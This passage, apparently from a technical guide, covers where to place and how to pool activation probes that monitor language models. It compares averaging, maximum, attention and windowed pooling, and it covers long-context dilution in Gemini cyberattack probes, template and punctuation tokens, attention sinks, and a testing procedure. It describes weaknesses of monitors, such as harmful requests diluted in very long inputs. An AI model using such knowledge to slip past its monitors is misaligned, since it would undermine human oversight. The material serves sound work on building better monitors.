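- In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the last token beat the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment. They had fitted the direction at the last token, which probably favoured it.
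- *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements that models make up. Taking the maximum of each number in the raw vectors was worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings. When a small network processed each token before pooling, the maximum was better in all twelve.
- *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) built monitors that can move from one model to another, and learned attention did worse than the average. When harmful examples are rare, training gives the query little reason to pick out the tokens that matter. Attention and the average performed similarly in ordinary probes on a single model.

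These results favour averaging over tokens or weighting them with attention when the evidence is spread out, and reading the last token when the evidence is near the end. Taking the maximum over tokens suits evidence that a few tokens carry on their own, but it is the most sensitive to a single misleading token.

#### A high AUC can hide a weak monitor

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one, usually chosen to keep false alarms rare. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, a monitor with those rates would flag 43 of them, along with 999 of the others. It would be more useful as a first filter that passes cases to a slower, more accurate check than as grounds for acting against a user.

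The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. Two pooling methods with the same AUC can differ widely at the threshold a monitor will use, so designers should compare them at that threshold.

#### Long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how much pooling matters when a short harmful request is surrounded by very long text. The paper's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts except where the table says otherwise. The long test prompts contained whole codebases, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

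| Pooling | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Learned attention | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Learned attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum, in training and in use | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Learned attention in training, maximum in use | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Highest attention average in any ten-token window | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
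| No probe: Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to classify the prompt | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The average fails through dilution. If a request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it supplies about 0.01% of the average.

With learned attention, this problem still occurs, but only in longer texts. Suppose each token of the request gets an attention score 8 higher than the other tokens, which makes its weight $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times theirs. The request then receives 99.7% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, but about 25% in one of 900,000.

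The maximum has the opposite problem, because every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering the monitor, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

The windowed probe takes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A short request can fill a window, so the rest of the text doesn't dilute it, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

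These results come from one model and one kind of misuse, and the differences between the best probes were not statistically significant. Ordinary attention probes did very well when the training data resembled the data in use. A designer should therefore first find out how long real inputs are and where the evidence can occur in them.

### Template tokens and punctuation

A chat model's input includes template tokens, which the software adds to mark where each turn begins and ends. In a causal model, the template tokens after the user's message can attend to all of it, so they are natural places for the model to store a summary of it.

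*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared three such positions in Gemma-3 and Qwen-3: the marker that closes the user's turn, the marker that names the assistant, and the last token before the reply. These positions carried the strongest signal about the model's preferences, and steering there had the largest effect. In Gemma, the three positions scored within 0.01 of one another, and averaging over the words of the task did clearly worse.

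*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the same idea while a reply is still being written. The method temporarily inserts the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the unfinished reply and applies a probe there. In every model family tested, and at every layer, this probe distinguished safe from harmful replies more accurately than a probe on the last generated token. Accuracy was measured on the training data, so the result is better evidence that the signal exists than of how well a monitor would work in practice.

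Bajwa and Poesio, by contrast, excluded template tokens from their high-stakes probes. These tokens made up 53% of a training example and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the average. This is compatible with the other results, because a single template token after the message can be a good place to read even if averaging over all of them is harmful.

Removing the template tokens may still have lowered Bajwa and Poesio's score. Their attention probe scored 0.755 on a dataset where McKenzie and colleagues' probe, which kept the tokens, scored about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' finding that their probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one, so size probably explains only part of it. Nobody has tested whether the missing tokens explain some of the rest.

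#### Do full stops hold summaries?

A language model's vector at a full stop often contains a readable record of the sentence before it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate six-layer network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at full stops in seven language models. The network always reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. It typically reproduced lists of three to five words without error more than 85% of the time, and complex sentences more than half the time. A linear probe might recover less than a six-layer network, and the result doesn't show that the language models use this record.

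Some models do use the summary stored at punctuation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that patching what attention heads read from commas reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as patching the phrases before the commas (38%). Patching a full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase before it when no irrelevant text followed the phrase, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did. The model apparently relied more on the summary as the original words became more distant.

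Other models seem to depend on punctuation much less. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They then zeroed either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of 12 layers. The same was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in no layers in Gemma.

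Zeroing almost every token is a harsh test. The question mark also normally ends the prompt, where a causal model produces its answer, so part of the GPT-2 result may be due to the last position rather than punctuation. When the team instead replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt, the answers often changed to match the new vector in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, mainly around layer 4, but hardly at all in Gemma.

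Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that deleting commas, articles and other minor words from prompts lowered scores on tests of knowledge and long-text reasoning. Deletion removes places where the model could store a summary, but it also changes the text, and either could explain the lower scores. Full stops are worth including among the positions a monitor might read, but a result from one model is not a good guide to another.

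### How one sink spoils an average

An attention sink with a very long vector can dominate a pooled vector even if it carries no information about the input. Take a text of 100 tokens, in which 99 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 10 and the first token is a sink of length 1,000. If the ordinary vectors point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, and the length of their sum is

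$$\sqrt{99 \times 10^2} \approx 99.5.$$

The sink is therefore ten times as long as the sum of everything else. The table compares two texts that share only the sink.

| Treatment | Length of the ordinary tokens' sum | Length of the sink | Cosine similarity of the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Sink dropped | 99.5 | – | About 0 |
| Every vector scaled to length 1 first | 9.95 | 1 | 0.01 |

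Without correcting for the sink, the two texts look almost identical. Dividing by 100 to get the average doesn't make them easier to tell apart, because it shrinks the sink and the other tokens by the same factor.

A linear probe is less vulnerable than a comparison by cosine similarity. If every text has the same sink and the same length, the sink adds the same amount to every score, and the probe's threshold can offset it. Problems arise when lengths vary. Suppose an ordinary token scores 1 on average when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and the sink always scores 100, as it would if its cosine similarity to the probe's direction were 0.1.

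| Text | Average score, sink included | Average score, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, property absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 tokens, property present | 1.99 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens, property absent | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens, property present | 1.10 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.5 works well for the longer texts but flags every short one. The probe can learn to avoid the sink's direction if its training texts vary in length, but texts of similar length don't train it to do this.

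Maximum pooling does even worse here. An ordinary vector of length 10 can't score above 10 on a probe direction of length 1, so the sink's 100 is the highest score in every text.

In a causal model, dropping the first token loses no information about the rest of the prompt. Sinks at other positions may hold useful information, so scaling every vector is safer than dropping tokens when the sinks' positions are unknown. McCoy and colleagues instead rescaled each number in the vector by its average and spread across examples, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate.

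A fixed cutoff for when a vector is "too long" won't carry over from one model to another. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance of a vector's entries was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

### A placement procedure

1. **Set the aim and the deadline.** Decide whether the monitor has to detect a property or track what drives the output. A monitor that must act before the reply begins can read only the prompt, while one that checks finished replies can read both.

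2. **List candidate positions.** For a chat model, these include the last word of the message, the template tokens after it, full stops, the average over the words, and short windows. For an image model, they include the classification token, individual patches, the patch average and any registers. Try each at several layers.

3. **Exclude positions that can't see the input.** In a causal model, this rules out the first token and any marker before the user's message. A quick check is to run two different messages behind the same system prompt. If the vector at a position is identical both times, no probe there can tell the messages apart.

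4. **Probe each remaining candidate.** Drop known sinks or scale the vectors, and train a new probe for every combination of position, layer and pooling. Train a second set on random labels as a control.

5. **Compare them under realistic conditions.** Fix the false-alarm rate that the system can afford, and measure how many real cases each probe catches. The test inputs should differ from the training data in source and length. Kramár and colleagues also varied where the harmful request occurred, placing it at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Inputs that share only a telling word with real cases are useful too. A probe of McKenzie and colleagues flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until they removed the word "emergency".

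6. **Confirm use if the aim requires it.** Replace the vectors at the chosen position with realistic ones from other inputs, and patch in vectors from an input on which the model behaves differently. If the probe reads an average, change all the tokens that go into it. When the output doesn't follow, test the position together with likely backups before ruling it out. A position that fails can still serve for detection, but an alarm there is not evidence of why the model produced its output.

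7. **Repeat after every model update.** Keep the test inputs and run them again, along with the causal tests if step 6 applied. Carrying an old probe over is a reasonable start but not a substitute for testing. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between model families with a linear map, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, which would turn an AUC of 0.90 into one between 0.82 and 0.86. Two versions of the same model probably differ less than two families do. Retraining may also need few new labels, since McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used.
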